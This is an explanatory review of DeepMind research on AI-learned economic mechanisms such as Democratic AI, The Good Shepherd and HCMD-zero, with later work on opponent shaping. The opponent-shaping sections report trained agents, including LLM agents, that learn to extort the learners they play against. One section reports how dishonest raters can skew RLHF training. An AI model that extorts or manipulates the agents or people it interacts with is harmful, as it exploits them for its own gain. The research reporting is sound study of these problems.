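# Christopher Summerfield's DeepMind research on AI mechanism design after Democratic AI

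## Democratic AI and the problems it left open

Democratic AI is a method for training a neural network to divide money among the members of a group in a way that the members will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) and tested it on several thousand people who played an investment game online for real money. Between 2022 and 2025, overlapping teams published three further studies, each addressing a problem that the first had left open.

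Christopher Summerfield, whom the University of Oxford lists as Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience and a staff scientist at DeepMind, co-authored all four papers but was not first author of any. Raphael Koster and Jan Balaguer shared first authorship of the Democratic AI paper. Its preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists Summerfield as one of eight people who conceived, analysed and wrote up the work, and as joint supervisor with Matthew Botvinick.

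The DeepMind papers belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce the outcome the designer wants. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review that Summerfield co-wrote, gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than the asset is worth to them, but if the winner pays only the second-highest bid, a rational buyer does best by bidding the true value. In these papers, a mechanism is the rule that decides who gets what in a game, whether a person wrote the rule or a neural network learned it.

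These games are social dilemmas, in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's. A standard laboratory example is the public goods game. Each player receives some money (the endowment) and decides how much to put into a common fund, which then grows and is split equally among the players. With four players and a fund that grows by a factor of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute. Everyone does better if everyone contributes than if no one does, but each player does better still by keeping their money and collecting a share of what the others put in, which economists call free riding. When people play this game repeatedly, contributions tend to fall.

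### The public investment game

Koster and colleagues changed the standard game in two ways: endowments could be unequal, and the fund no longer had to go back in equal parts. Four players play ten rounds. One of them, the "head" player, receives 10 coins every round. The other three, the "tail" players, all receive the same smaller or equal amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decides how many coins to contribute, the fund grows by 1.6, and the mechanism divides it. A player *i* with endowment *e*ᵢ who contributes *c*ᵢ coins ends the round with

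*e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × 1.6 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)

where *w*ᵢ is the fraction of the fund that the mechanism gives to that player. The four weights add up to 1, so a mechanism can shift money between players but cannot create or destroy any.

The team compared its learned mechanism with three simple hand-written baselines, which it named after positions in political philosophy. "Strict egalitarian" gives everyone a quarter of the fund. "Libertarian" divides the fund in proportion to the amount each player contributed, so each gets back 1.6 times what they put in. "Liberal egalitarian" divides it in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed, so a player who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets the same share as one who gives 10 out of 10.

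Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the tail players contribute everything they have. The table shows how many coins the head player and each tail player hold at the end of the round.

| Head player contributes | Strict egalitarian: head / each tail | Libertarian: head / each tail | Liberal egalitarian: head / each tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.8 / 4.8 | 10 / 6.4 | 10 / 6.4 |
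| 5 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 13 / 6.4 | 8.9 / 7.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 / 8.8 | 16 / 6.4 | 8.8 / 8.8 |

Under equal division, the head player loses 0.6 coins for every coin contributed. Under the libertarian rule, the head player gains 0.6 coins instead, but the tail players get nothing from the head player's contributions and finish far behind. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players end with 8.8 coins instead of 6.4 if the head player contributes everything. But the head player has no reason to do so, because contributing all ten coins earns a quarter of the fund, the same share each tail player gets for contributing four, and the head player would have been better off keeping all ten. Tail players cast three of the four votes, so a mechanism has to benefit them to win, but the head player holds nearly half the money and can stop contributing it.

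People behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions under equal division fell over the ten rounds, while under the libertarian rule head players contributed more as the game went on. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins soon learned to contribute, but head players' contributions stayed flat, and head players gave less when the others were poorer. (When all four endowments are equal, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules give identical payouts, and the disincentive disappears.)

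### Training a mechanism to win votes

Democratic AI starts from recordings of people playing in groups. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal division, then ten rounds under "referee" A and ten under "referee" B, which were two different mechanisms. Nobody explained the mechanisms' rules to the players, who had to work them out from what they were paid. Each player then voted for A or B and played four more paid rounds. The chance of getting A in those rounds equalled A's share of the group's four votes, so players had nothing to gain by voting against their real preference.

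The team used 4,809 ten-round games from pilot sessions, played under a variety of mechanisms, to build virtual players, which are neural networks that stand in for people. The mechanism needed so many training games that using real people would have been too slow and expensive. At each round, the network receives all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, and gives a probability to every number of coins that one particular player might contribute next. It is trained by imitation learning, which adjusts the network so that its predictions match what people did as closely as possible. The network has a memory, so its prediction can depend on the whole game so far.

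Votes came from a formula instead. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout from the fund relative to their endowment. The team added up each virtual player's relative payouts under the two mechanisms and used an S-shaped (logistic) curve to convert the difference into a probability of voting for each. With the slope the team chose, a virtual player who receives one endowment more under A than under B, in total over the ten rounds, votes for A about 80% of the time. The formula gives more weight to each coin a poorer player receives. One extra coin is a quarter of a 4-coin endowment but only a tenth of a 10-coin one, so it does more to win a tail player's vote than the head player's.

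The mechanism is another neural network, which receives the endowments and contributions for the current round and outputs the four weights. Koster and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, in this case votes. At each of 10,000 training steps, they simulated 512 games under the network and 512 under a rival mechanism, calculated how the virtual players would vote, and adjusted the network in the direction that would have won more votes. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won an earlier simulated tournament among hand-written rules that blended the three baselines in different proportions.

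In the last step, the team tried the mechanism on new people. The team then added the data from these trials to the recordings, retrained the virtual players and the mechanism, and repeated the process until it had the version used in the final tests.

### The policy and the vote

The team gave the mechanism no memory, so its policy depends only on the current round and can be drawn as a map from contributions to shares. The map looks broadly liberal egalitarian, with payouts that follow the fraction of the endowment a player contributes. It departs from that baseline at the low end, where players who give less than about half of their endowment get almost nothing back. Since the weights must add up to 1, the share they lose goes to the more generous players.

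In the main experiment, 2,508 new participants compared this mechanism with the baselines. It won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against strict egalitarian, 450 of 740 (61%) against libertarian, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against liberal egalitarian. All three results were well beyond chance in statistical tests that accounted for the shared experience of players in the same group.

The learned mechanism's margin over the liberal egalitarian rule, the best hand-written one, is small, though, and depends on how equal the players are. It took 64.5% of the vote with equal endowments and 54.5% with tail endowments of 6 or 8 coins. Under the most unequal endowments, where the conflict between the head player and the majority is sharpest, it took 47.4%, which the team reads as no reliable difference. There may have been little left to improve in the 10, 2, 2, 2 game, since the liberal egalitarian rule was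 optimal there in the team's own simulations.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the virtual players with "rational" ones, which simply adjusted their contributions to earn more, and trained a second mechanism on those. This mechanism came to pay mostly the tail players. When real people played under it, the head players quickly stopped contributing and everyone ended up poorer. Of 736 people, 421 (57%) preferred the original mechanism. The two mechanisms did about equally well when endowments were equal, so training on human data seems to have helped mainly when players started out unequal.

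The other experiment compared the learned mechanism with human referees. The team trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players in the 10, 4, 4, 4 game, 62.4% voted for the learned mechanism over the human referee. Unlike the network, the referees could remember who had behaved badly in earlier rounds, but their payouts followed contributions less closely, and they gave too little to tail players who had contributed most of what they had. Their training was short compared with the roughly five million simulated games in which the network learned, so the result is better evidence about people's intuition than about the best rule a person could devise.

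Whether the method is democratic is disputed. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, called it "experimental economics coupled with machine learning" and objected that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. A system that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for that. Tacchetti and colleagues largely accept the point, and write that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy". Koster and colleagues had themselves warned that a method built on majority votes could be turned against minorities. The problem was less pressing in their game because the outnumbered player was the richest, but the method does not guarantee that this will be the case elsewhere. Koster and colleagues presented the method as a way to design policies for people to consider,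 and rejected handing policy decisions to an AI.

### What the later studies changed

The virtual players could react to their payouts during a game, but their reactions were modelled on recordings of people under other mechanisms, and the models stayed fixed while the new mechanism was trained. In effect, each training run assumed that people would respond to the new mechanism as they had to earlier ones. Real people may adapt in ways that the recordings never captured. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a good mechanism requires good models of people, and those models require data on how people behave under that mechanism. Repeating the cycle of recording and training reduces the problem but does not remove it, because each new mechanism again takes the virtual players beyond their data. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) approached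 the problem by training a mechanism on simulated players who keep learning as they play.

Democratic AI also needed a rival to train against, because people voted by choosing between two mechanisms. For the investment game, the team could draw candidates from a long literature and run a tournament among them. A less familiar problem may have no good candidates, and a mechanism that has only learned to beat a weak rival may itself be weak. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) set out to learn from people's votes without any rival design, and replaced the hand-made voting formula with a learned one.

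The investment game was also forgiving, because its fund did not carry over from one round to the next. If nobody contributed, the players lost the gains of that round and received their full endowments again in the next. In fisheries and forests, what people take today reduces what is there tomorrow. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave the mechanism a memory and a pool that could run out. They trained it to maximise the players' total earnings over the whole game instead of their votes.

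## The Good Shepherd: training a mechanism on players who learn

Virtual players respond to a new mechanism as people responded to older ones. One remedy is to let them keep learning while the mechanism trains. But if both sides learn at once and at a similar pace, each adjusts to what the other did a moment ago, so the mechanism always fits the players' past behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step to the same side.

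In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer and colleagues dealt with the problem by never letting the two sides learn at the same time. They presented the paper as a poster at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

### Two nested loops

Training runs in two loops, one inside the other, an arrangement known as bilevel optimisation. The inner loop starts with new simulated players whose policies are random. They play repeatedly under a mechanism that does not change, and after each game every player adjusts their policy a little in the direction that earns them more:

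θₚ ← θₚ + γₚ ∇*R*ₚ

Here θₚ is the set of numbers that define the player's policy, and *R*ₚ is the player's return, or payoff from one game. The gradient ∇*R*ₚ is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the return fastest, and γₚ sets the size of the step. Updating the policy this way is called gradient ascent.

The outer loop changes the mechanism once per set of players, after they have finished learning. It uses the mechanism's return from every game along the way, from the players' first clumsy attempts to their last:

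θₘ ← θₘ + γₘ ∇(*R*ₘ(1) + *R*ₘ(2) + … + *R*ₘ(*T*))

New, untrained players then replace the old ones, and the inner loop starts again. In the two-player games, Balaguer and colleagues gave each player 50 learning steps and updated the mechanism 10,000 times. Because the outer loop adds up the mechanism's score across all the learning steps, a mechanism that leads players to a good outcome quickly scores higher than one that does so slowly.

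The second gradient is hard to calculate because a change to the mechanism affects its return both directly and indirectly, through what the players go on to learn. The team calculated it in two ways. The first, differentiable mechanism design, uses calculus to trace the effect of each change through every learning step. This requires full access to the players' policies, their learning rule and the rules of the game.

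The second version uses evolution strategies and needs no such access. For each update, the team makes 256 copies of the mechanism, adds random noise to each, and runs a complete inner loop with every copy. If ε is the noise added to a copy, *S* is that copy's summed return and σ is the scale of the noise (1 in these experiments), then the average of ε × *S* / σ over the 256 copies estimates the gradient. The mechanism moves towards the random changes that led to higher returns. Only this version could in principle train on real people, since nobody can differentiate a person's learning. But 10,000 updates would require 2.56 million learning histories, so the team used simulated players here too.

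"The Good Shepherd" calls its result "an oracle agent" in the subtitle and its method an "oracle-style benchmark" in the conclusion. In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that a practical system would not have. A government, for example, cannot test a tax on millions of fresh populations and watch each one learn. The method shows how well a mechanism could steer learners if its designer could run such tests, which gives a standard for judging more practical methods.

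### Twelve two-player games

The first tests used 12 repeated games in which two players each choose between two actions. The mechanism was one of the two players and maximised its own return. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After training, the team froze the mechanism and paired it with new learners.

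They compared it with simple fixed strategies such as always defecting, random play and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. When they tested the differentiable version, they also included LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Where an ordinary learner improves its return against the opponent's current policy, LOLA uses the policy the opponent will have after one more learning step, and accounts for its own influence on that step.

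In 11 of the 12 games, the trained mechanism did as well as the best alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did significantly better than every alternative, including LOLA and tit-for-tat. In that game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The usual payoffs on this scale are 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector.

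Tit-for-tat teaches a learner to cooperate, and then earns −1 per round. A mechanism can earn more than that if, for example, it answers cooperation with cooperation only 60% of the time and always answers defection with defection. This example is an illustration, not the policy that the training found.

| The player always… | Tit-for-tat: player / mechanism | 60% rule: player / mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
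| cooperates | −1 / −1 | −1.8 / −0.6 |
| defects | −2 / −2 | −2 / −2 |

A player who always cooperates under the 60% rule earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8, which is better than the −2 from always defecting. A self-interested learner will therefore learn to cooperate, and the mechanism earns 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other side's by 2, so a player gains from cooperating as long as the mechanism reciprocates more than half the time. A mechanism could go down to 51% and take even more from a player who has learned to cooperate. But the player would then have almost no reason to learn, and the slow start would lower the mechanism's summed return.

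The 60% rule is a form of zero-determinant extortion, a class of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two sides' payoffs that favours the extortioner, while cooperating remains in the learner's interest (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*). Under the 60% rule, whatever the player does, the mechanism's average payoff exceeds −2 by seven times as much as the player's does. Lu and colleagues developed a similar method, M-FOS, at about the same time, and it also arrived at extortion. Their results also suggest why LOLA fell short. Against an ordinary learner, LOLA earned −1.30 per round and M-FOS earned −0.51, a gap they attribute to LOLA looking only one learning step ahead.

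The Good Shepherd's method can train a mechanism to exploit players as well as to help them, depending on the return that the designers choose for the outer loop. That return was the mechanism's own payoff in the two-player games and the players' average welfare in the paper's other game.

### The test with people

That other game is a single-round version of the public investment game. Balaguer and colleagues used the differentiable method to train a small neural network to divide the fund, with 5,000 updates and ten learning steps per set of players. They compared the network with the strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, which the paper calls by other names, and with a rule that divided the fund at random.

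Since the whole fund goes back to the players, average welfare depends only on how much they contribute. Who ends up with the money matters to the objective only where it affects contributions. The libertarian rule already makes contributing everything the best choice for each player, so self-interested learners would reach the highest possible welfare under it if they had enough time. When the learned mechanism beats that rule in simulation, it must be because players learn faster under it. Learning under the libertarian rule is slow. With the update rule above and the team's step size of 0.1, a player with an endowment of 0.3 raises their contribution by less than 2% of their endowment per step. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest something similar about Democratic AI, whose mechanism over-rewarded contributions when endowments were equal, presumably so that people would learn the best strategy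 sooner.

For the human test, the team recruited 236 groups of four online and gave the players endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Average welfare could therefore range from 0.55, if nobody contributed, to 0.88, if everybody contributed everything. After a tutorial and a game under equal division, each group played ten steps under each of two mechanisms, drawn from the learned one and the four baselines. Players received a bonus proportional to their total return. The learned mechanism produced higher average returns than the baselines, much as it had in simulation. The paper shows this as curves with standard errors and reports no significance test.

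However, the analysis leaves out 39% of all responses, the equivalent of about one and a half players in every group of four. When someone dropped out, the software made random moves in their place, and the team later removed those moves from the analysis. The random moves still affected the remaining data, because the people who stayed had drawn their payouts from a fund that included random contributions, and had learned from those payouts. People may also have been more likely to quit under a mechanism that paid them badly, in which case the remaining players would make it look better than it was. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the votes in Democratic AI.

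The two studies also sit awkwardly together. The Good Shepherd's simulated players are self-interested in much the same way as the "rational" ones in Democratic AI, which had produced a mechanism that drove real head players to stop contributing. This is not a flat contradiction, since one study counted votes against a mechanism trained on human data and the other measured earnings against hand-written rules. But Balaguer and colleagues did not test their mechanism against one trained on imitations of people, so it remains unclear which kind of simulated player is the better substitute. (HCMD-zero keeps the imitations and collects new human data for each new mechanism.)

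### Later work on shaping learners

Researchers now call this line of work opponent shaping or co-player shaping. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, tested the Good Shepherd alongside M-FOS and a new method called Shaper. Andrea Tacchetti co-wrote both this paper and the original Good Shepherd paper. The table gives the average payoff per round for the trained agent and the learner it faced. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

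| Trained agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: agent / learner | Matching Pennies: agent / learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (two ordinary learners) | −2.0 / −2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 / −1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 / −2.3 | 0.8 / −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1 / −2.8 | 0.9 / −0.9 |

The Good Shepherd's weakness is its lack of memory. Its policy stays the same while the learner changes, so in Matching Pennies the learner can exploit any departure from random play. It also failed to adapt when the learner suddenly stopped learning, whereas Shaper, which remembers earlier games with the same opponent, changed its play. The two stronger methods did better for the agent, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent and learner together lost 2.9 points per round under either one, compared with 2.3 under the Good Shepherd.

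Khan and colleagues also moved beyond small games. They used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents walk around a grid, see only part of it and collect tokens that determine how they play. Two ordinary learners earned 5.6 each. When Shaper played, it earned 22.4 and its opponent 21.5. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a shaping algorithm that handles more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) comes closer to the original purpose. Its planner is trained to maximise the agents' total return. It infers hidden traits such as skill from the agents' behaviour, and learns to use these to predict how they will respond.

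The Good Shepherd trained on simple learners, so it had no practice with players who were themselves trying to shape its behaviour. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents trained to shape ordinary learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma extort them, with policies close to Press and Dyson's. When two such agents then trained against each other, they stopped extorting and began to cooperate. But agents that trained only against other shapers kept defecting, because they needed to train with ordinary learners too to discover that their behaviour could influence other players.

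In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without dividing agents into fast learners and slow shapers. They trained agents against a varied pool of opponents until the agents could adapt to an unfamiliar opponent within a single game. That ability made the agents vulnerable to extortion, and when they tried to extort each other, they again ended up cooperating. The experiments covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma.

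Language models can play either role. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to shape another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. The team then changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. The same algorithm now led to cooperation, and the shaper earned 5.88 and its opponent 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, which resembles the Good Shepherd's welfare objective. That shifted the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects.

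The experiments by Khan, Meulemans, Weis, Garcia Segura and their colleagues all used simulated players, so they don't fill the gaps in the human data. Better shaping also doesn't settle what a mechanism should aim for. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had an AI agent redesign a system that writes programs for players in a game where someone must clean a river before apples will grow. When the objective was total output, the agent never added an explicit rule for sharing the cleaning fairly. When the objective was the return of the worst-off player, it added one in every run, and with one of the models total output was only about 1% lower. A single program controlled all the players, so there were no self-interested learners to shape, but a mechanism that shapes learners depends on its designers' choice of objective in the same way.

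If the designers do not disclose their mechanism, outsiders may still be able to work it out. *DIML* (2026) proposes reconstructing an unknown mechanism from records of how learning agents behaved under it. Auditors could then examine the mechanism, but only after players had been subject to it.

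## HCMD-zero: learning a mechanism from votes alone

HCMD-zero responds to the circularity that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, in which a mechanism and the models of people used to train it depend on each other. Whereas The Good Shepherd trained on simulated learners, HCMD-zero goes back to real people. They play under a crude mechanism, their decisions help train a slightly better one, new people play under that, and so on.

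HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design, and "zero" refers to the amount of prior knowledge the method is meant to need. Balaguer and colleagues presented it at an ICLR workshop in 2022 and revised the paper that May. They used the same investment game and range of endowments as Democratic AI. Koster and colleagues had started with thousands of recorded games and trained their mechanism against the liberal egalitarian rule, whereas HCMD-zero starts with a random mechanism and trains it only against a copy of itself.

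### One training cycle

Each cycle starts with new groups of four people. Each group plays the game once under each of two copies of the current mechanism, and nobody tells the players that the copies are identical. Each player votes for the copy they would rather play under again, and the group plays a third game under the winner. All three games pay real money, so players have a reason to take the vote seriously.

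The team then fits two models of people to the data from all cycles so far. One predicts contributions and works much like the virtual players in Democratic AI. The other predicts votes, and replaces the formula that Koster's team had written by hand. It describes a game by 120 numbers: the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the game a score, *s*. The probability that a player votes for game 1 over game 2 is then

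exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Endowments are the same in both games and cancel out, so the prediction depends only on how the contributions and payouts differed.

The mechanism then trains by self-play, the technique behind DeepMind's programs for Go and StarCraft. Virtual players play under the mechanism and under a copy of it, the vote model predicts their votes, and the training algorithm changes the mechanism in the direction that would win more of them. As the mechanism improves, so does the copy, so the method needs no rival from outside. (The algorithm did use the known payoff rules of the investment game to calculate these changes efficiently, though other forms of reinforcement learning could take its place.)

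The team made 2,000 changes to the mechanism in each cycle and 10,000 in the last one. More changes per cycle would have moved the mechanism further from the human behavior in the models' training data, but fewer would have required more cycles and more paid participants.

Balaguer and colleagues decided when to stop training by running a tournament among all the versions so far, with 100 simulated games for each pair. Later versions beat earlier ones, but by smaller and smaller margins, and after the seventh cycle the gains were negligible. The tournament also checked for a known weakness of self-play, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so training can loop without improving anything. No such loop appeared. Virtual players cast all the votes in this tournament, so the evidence that each version improved on the last depends on how accurately those players model human voters.

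The seven cycles involved 414 groups, or 1,656 people, and cost about $40,000. Each group played three games, for a total of 1,242, about a quarter of the 4,809 used to build Democratic AI's virtual players.

### What a vote between identical copies reveals

Voting between two copies of the same mechanism can still be useful, because people play differently each time and the same rule can therefore produce very different games.

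Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the current mechanism divides the fund equally. In the first round of game A, the head player contributes 8 coins and each tail player contributes all 4, so the head player finishes the round with 10 coins and each tail player with 8. In the first round of game B, every player contributes 1 coin, so the head player finishes with 10.6 and each tail player with 4.6. If the games continue like this, the tail players will probably vote for game A.

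Because there is only one rule, participants' votes show which outcomes people like, not which rule is better. From hundreds of groups, the vote model learns which patterns of contributions and payouts win votes. Self-play then searches for a rule that produces more of those patterns.

This only works for outcomes that occur by chance under the current mechanism, or that are close enough for the models to extrapolate to, which is one reason to repeat the cycle. By the second game, players have had ten rounds to work out how the mechanism pays, and this may change how they contribute. Balaguer and colleagues nevertheless treat chance as the only difference between the two games.

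### Shifts in behaviour and the final policy

Models fitted to people's behaviour in one cycle predicted both contributions and votes steadily worse in each later cycle. The team measured this with cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to what people actually did. If people behaved the same way under every mechanism, the models should have predicted later cycles about equally well. Models often do worse on people they were not fitted to, but that alone would not explain why the errors kept growing. The result supports the earlier worry about Democratic AI's virtual players.

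Yet the two methods ended up with much the same policy. HCMD-zero's final mechanism broadly follows the liberal egalitarian rule, but players who contribute less than a certain fraction of their endowment get almost nothing back. The penalty became harsher during training. Take a game with endowments of 10, 8, 8 and 8, where the head player contributes nothing and the tail players contribute 2 coins each, so that the fund grows to 9.6 coins. The fourth version gave the head player about 17% of it, or 1.6 coins. The seventh gave 6.1%, or 0.6 coins. (The liberal egalitarian rule gives nothing at all to someone who contributes nothing, so the learned mechanism is stricter only towards players who contribute a little.)

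Democratic AI had learned a similar threshold while training against the liberal egalitarian rule. Since HCMD-zero found it without training against that rule, the threshold probably reflects what players in this game vote for. This result also means that behaviour shifts, though real, did not matter much here.

### The vote against the liberal egalitarian rule

In the final test, new players compared the seventh version of the learned mechanism with the liberal egalitarian rule. The learned mechanism won 54.3% of the votes (p < 0.06, in a test that allowed for similarities between players in the same group). If players had no real preference, a result at least this lopsided would occur in up to 6% of such experiments, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Assuming a two-sided test and a p-value close to 0.06, the true vote share could plausibly be about 50% to 59%.

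The two mechanisms otherwise had similar results, both in how much players contributed and in the balance between the group's productivity and its inequality.

The team's descriptions of this result are stronger than the evidence. In the workshop abstract, Balaguer and colleagues wrote that HCMD-zero's mechanisms were "consistently preferred by human participants over baseline alternatives". In the revised abstract, they made a more modest claim but still called the mechanism "preferred". In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues, who include five of the paper's seven authors, described it as "more popular than strong baseline social planning policies conceived by humans". The final test included only one such policy, and the mechanism's lead over it could be due to chance.

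Democratic AI won 54.5% against the same rule, with p below 0.002. The vote shares are almost identical, so HCMD-zero's p-value is probably weaker because there were fewer voters, not because its mechanism was worse. Even if read as a draw, the result is impressive, because HCMD-zero started from a random mechanism, used far less data, and roughly matched the best rule that Koster's team had found in a tournament of hand-written ones. The method would be most useful for a problem where nobody has a good rule to begin with, but the HCMD-zero team did not test it on one.

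### Majorities and strategic players

Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that a policy shaped by votes can only be as good as the democratic process behind it, and mention domination by the majority and strategic voting as dangers.

HCMD-zero can favor a majority at a minority's expense because it is trained to maximize the expected number of votes. Suppose a change to the mechanism makes each of the three tail players two percentage points more likely to vote for it, and the head player five points less likely. That change improves the objective, however much money the head player loses. The head player can retaliate by contributing less, but a minority without that leverage would have no protection. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully and developing better voting rules, but HCMD-zero does neither.

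Strategic voting is less of a problem within a single vote. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, summarise Allan Gibbard's theorem that any voting rule can be manipulated unless a single voter decides the result or there are only two options. HCMD-zero's players choose between two games, so someone who cares only about the third game should vote for the one they prefer. But the votes also train later mechanisms, which could follow any policy, so the exception for two options doesn't cover the training process as a whole.

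Players could also influence training through their contributions. If head players held back their coins whenever the mechanism paid them less than they wanted, the contribution model would learn that they contribute only when paid generously, and later mechanisms might pay them more. The people in the experiment had little reason to try this, since they would not play under those later mechanisms. Citizens would have more reason to try it with a real policy, because they would live under its later versions.

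Tacchetti and colleagues warn that players may try to sway the final policy. Language models face a closely parallel problem, although Tacchetti and colleagues regard it as peculiar to mechanism design. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, much as HCMD-zero's players compare pairs of games. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single dishonest rater can make the policy learned by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gets their way by exaggerating a preference about something that none of the raters, including the liar, cares about.

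That is a worst case, and it assumes a method that models each rater's preferences separately. HCMD-zero pools everyone's votes in one model, so one liar among 1,656 people would have little effect, though a coordinated group might have more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with *k* raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, or a quarter with four raters. This is because such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. As a compromise, they estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median, which limits how far one person can shift the result by exaggerating. Raters then gain less from lying as the amount of data grows. But their guarantee requires that a policy can adjust each relevant feature of the outcome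 independently. If those features are the players' payouts, the investment game doesn't meet this condition, because giving one player more of the fund leaves less for the others.

Another approach is to include manipulators in the training. Li and colleagues trained one network to choose the winner of an election and another to cast strategic votes for about 20% of the voters. The resulting voting rules resisted manipulation better than rules trained only on honest votes, both when the strategic voters knew only their own preferences and when they knew everyone's. When those voters also knew who would win if everyone voted honestly, they could still exploit the rules to some extent. HCMD-zero could similarly add strategic virtual players. But Li's team studied single elections, so their method does not cover people who vote one way now to change the mechanism later.

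*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists that as an unsolved problem. The review covers research that trains voting rules, auctions and other ways of combining preferences as neural networks. It includes earlier work on repeated auctions, which found that bidders can exploit a seller who learns from past bids, even if they don't fully know how the seller learns. An and Du also ask how to train against manipulation by coalitions of realistic size with limited information, the kind HCMD-zero would be most likely to face.

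### Exposing people to unfinished policies

Balaguer and colleagues say that perhaps the method's most important limitation is that it is only suitable where it is safe to gather data under an unfinished policy. A bad mechanism in the investment game costs people a few coins, but a half-trained tax system could do serious harm. They suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a mechanism trained on simulated data. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly propose starting from the best policy for rational players.

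Both solutions bring back some of the prior knowledge that HCMD-zero was designed to do without. Starting from rational players is also risky, because the mechanism Koster's team trained on them led real head players to stop contributing. Later cycles might correct a mechanism like that, but the first groups would still have to play under it.

Learning more from each game would reduce the number of people exposed. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* does this by training the planner partly in a learned simulation of the group. It estimates the agents' hidden traits from complete records of past games, and trains a second model to predict them during a game. The planner needed less training than a standard reinforcement learning method to perform as well at placing facilities and organising teams. When it set taxes without data on the agents' skills, it achieved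 about the same productivity as that method and more equality. HCMD-zero's mechanism, by contrast, uses only data from the current round, so it treats a habitual free rider the same as someone who has held back once.

The agents in those tests were all simulated. Real people who knew that their taxes depended on a planner's estimate of their skills would have a reason to hide those skills, and the planner would then be learning from deliberately misleading behaviour.

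## A learned allocator for a shared resource that can run out

The investment game gave players new endowments in every round. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game where the endowments come out of a shared pool that only the players can refill. Koster and Pîslar were joint first authors, and Summerfield was the last of the ten authors. Summerfield had already presented the main findings in a workshop talk, *Building a Sustainable Economy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

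The pool holds at most 200 units and starts full. In each round, the mechanism offers some or all of it to four players. Each player keeps part of their offer and returns the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If *R* is the size of the pool, then

next *R* = min(200, *R* − total offered + 1.4 × total returned)

A game lasts 40 rounds, and the pool cannot recover if it reaches zero. The players' surplus is the total amount they keep over the game.

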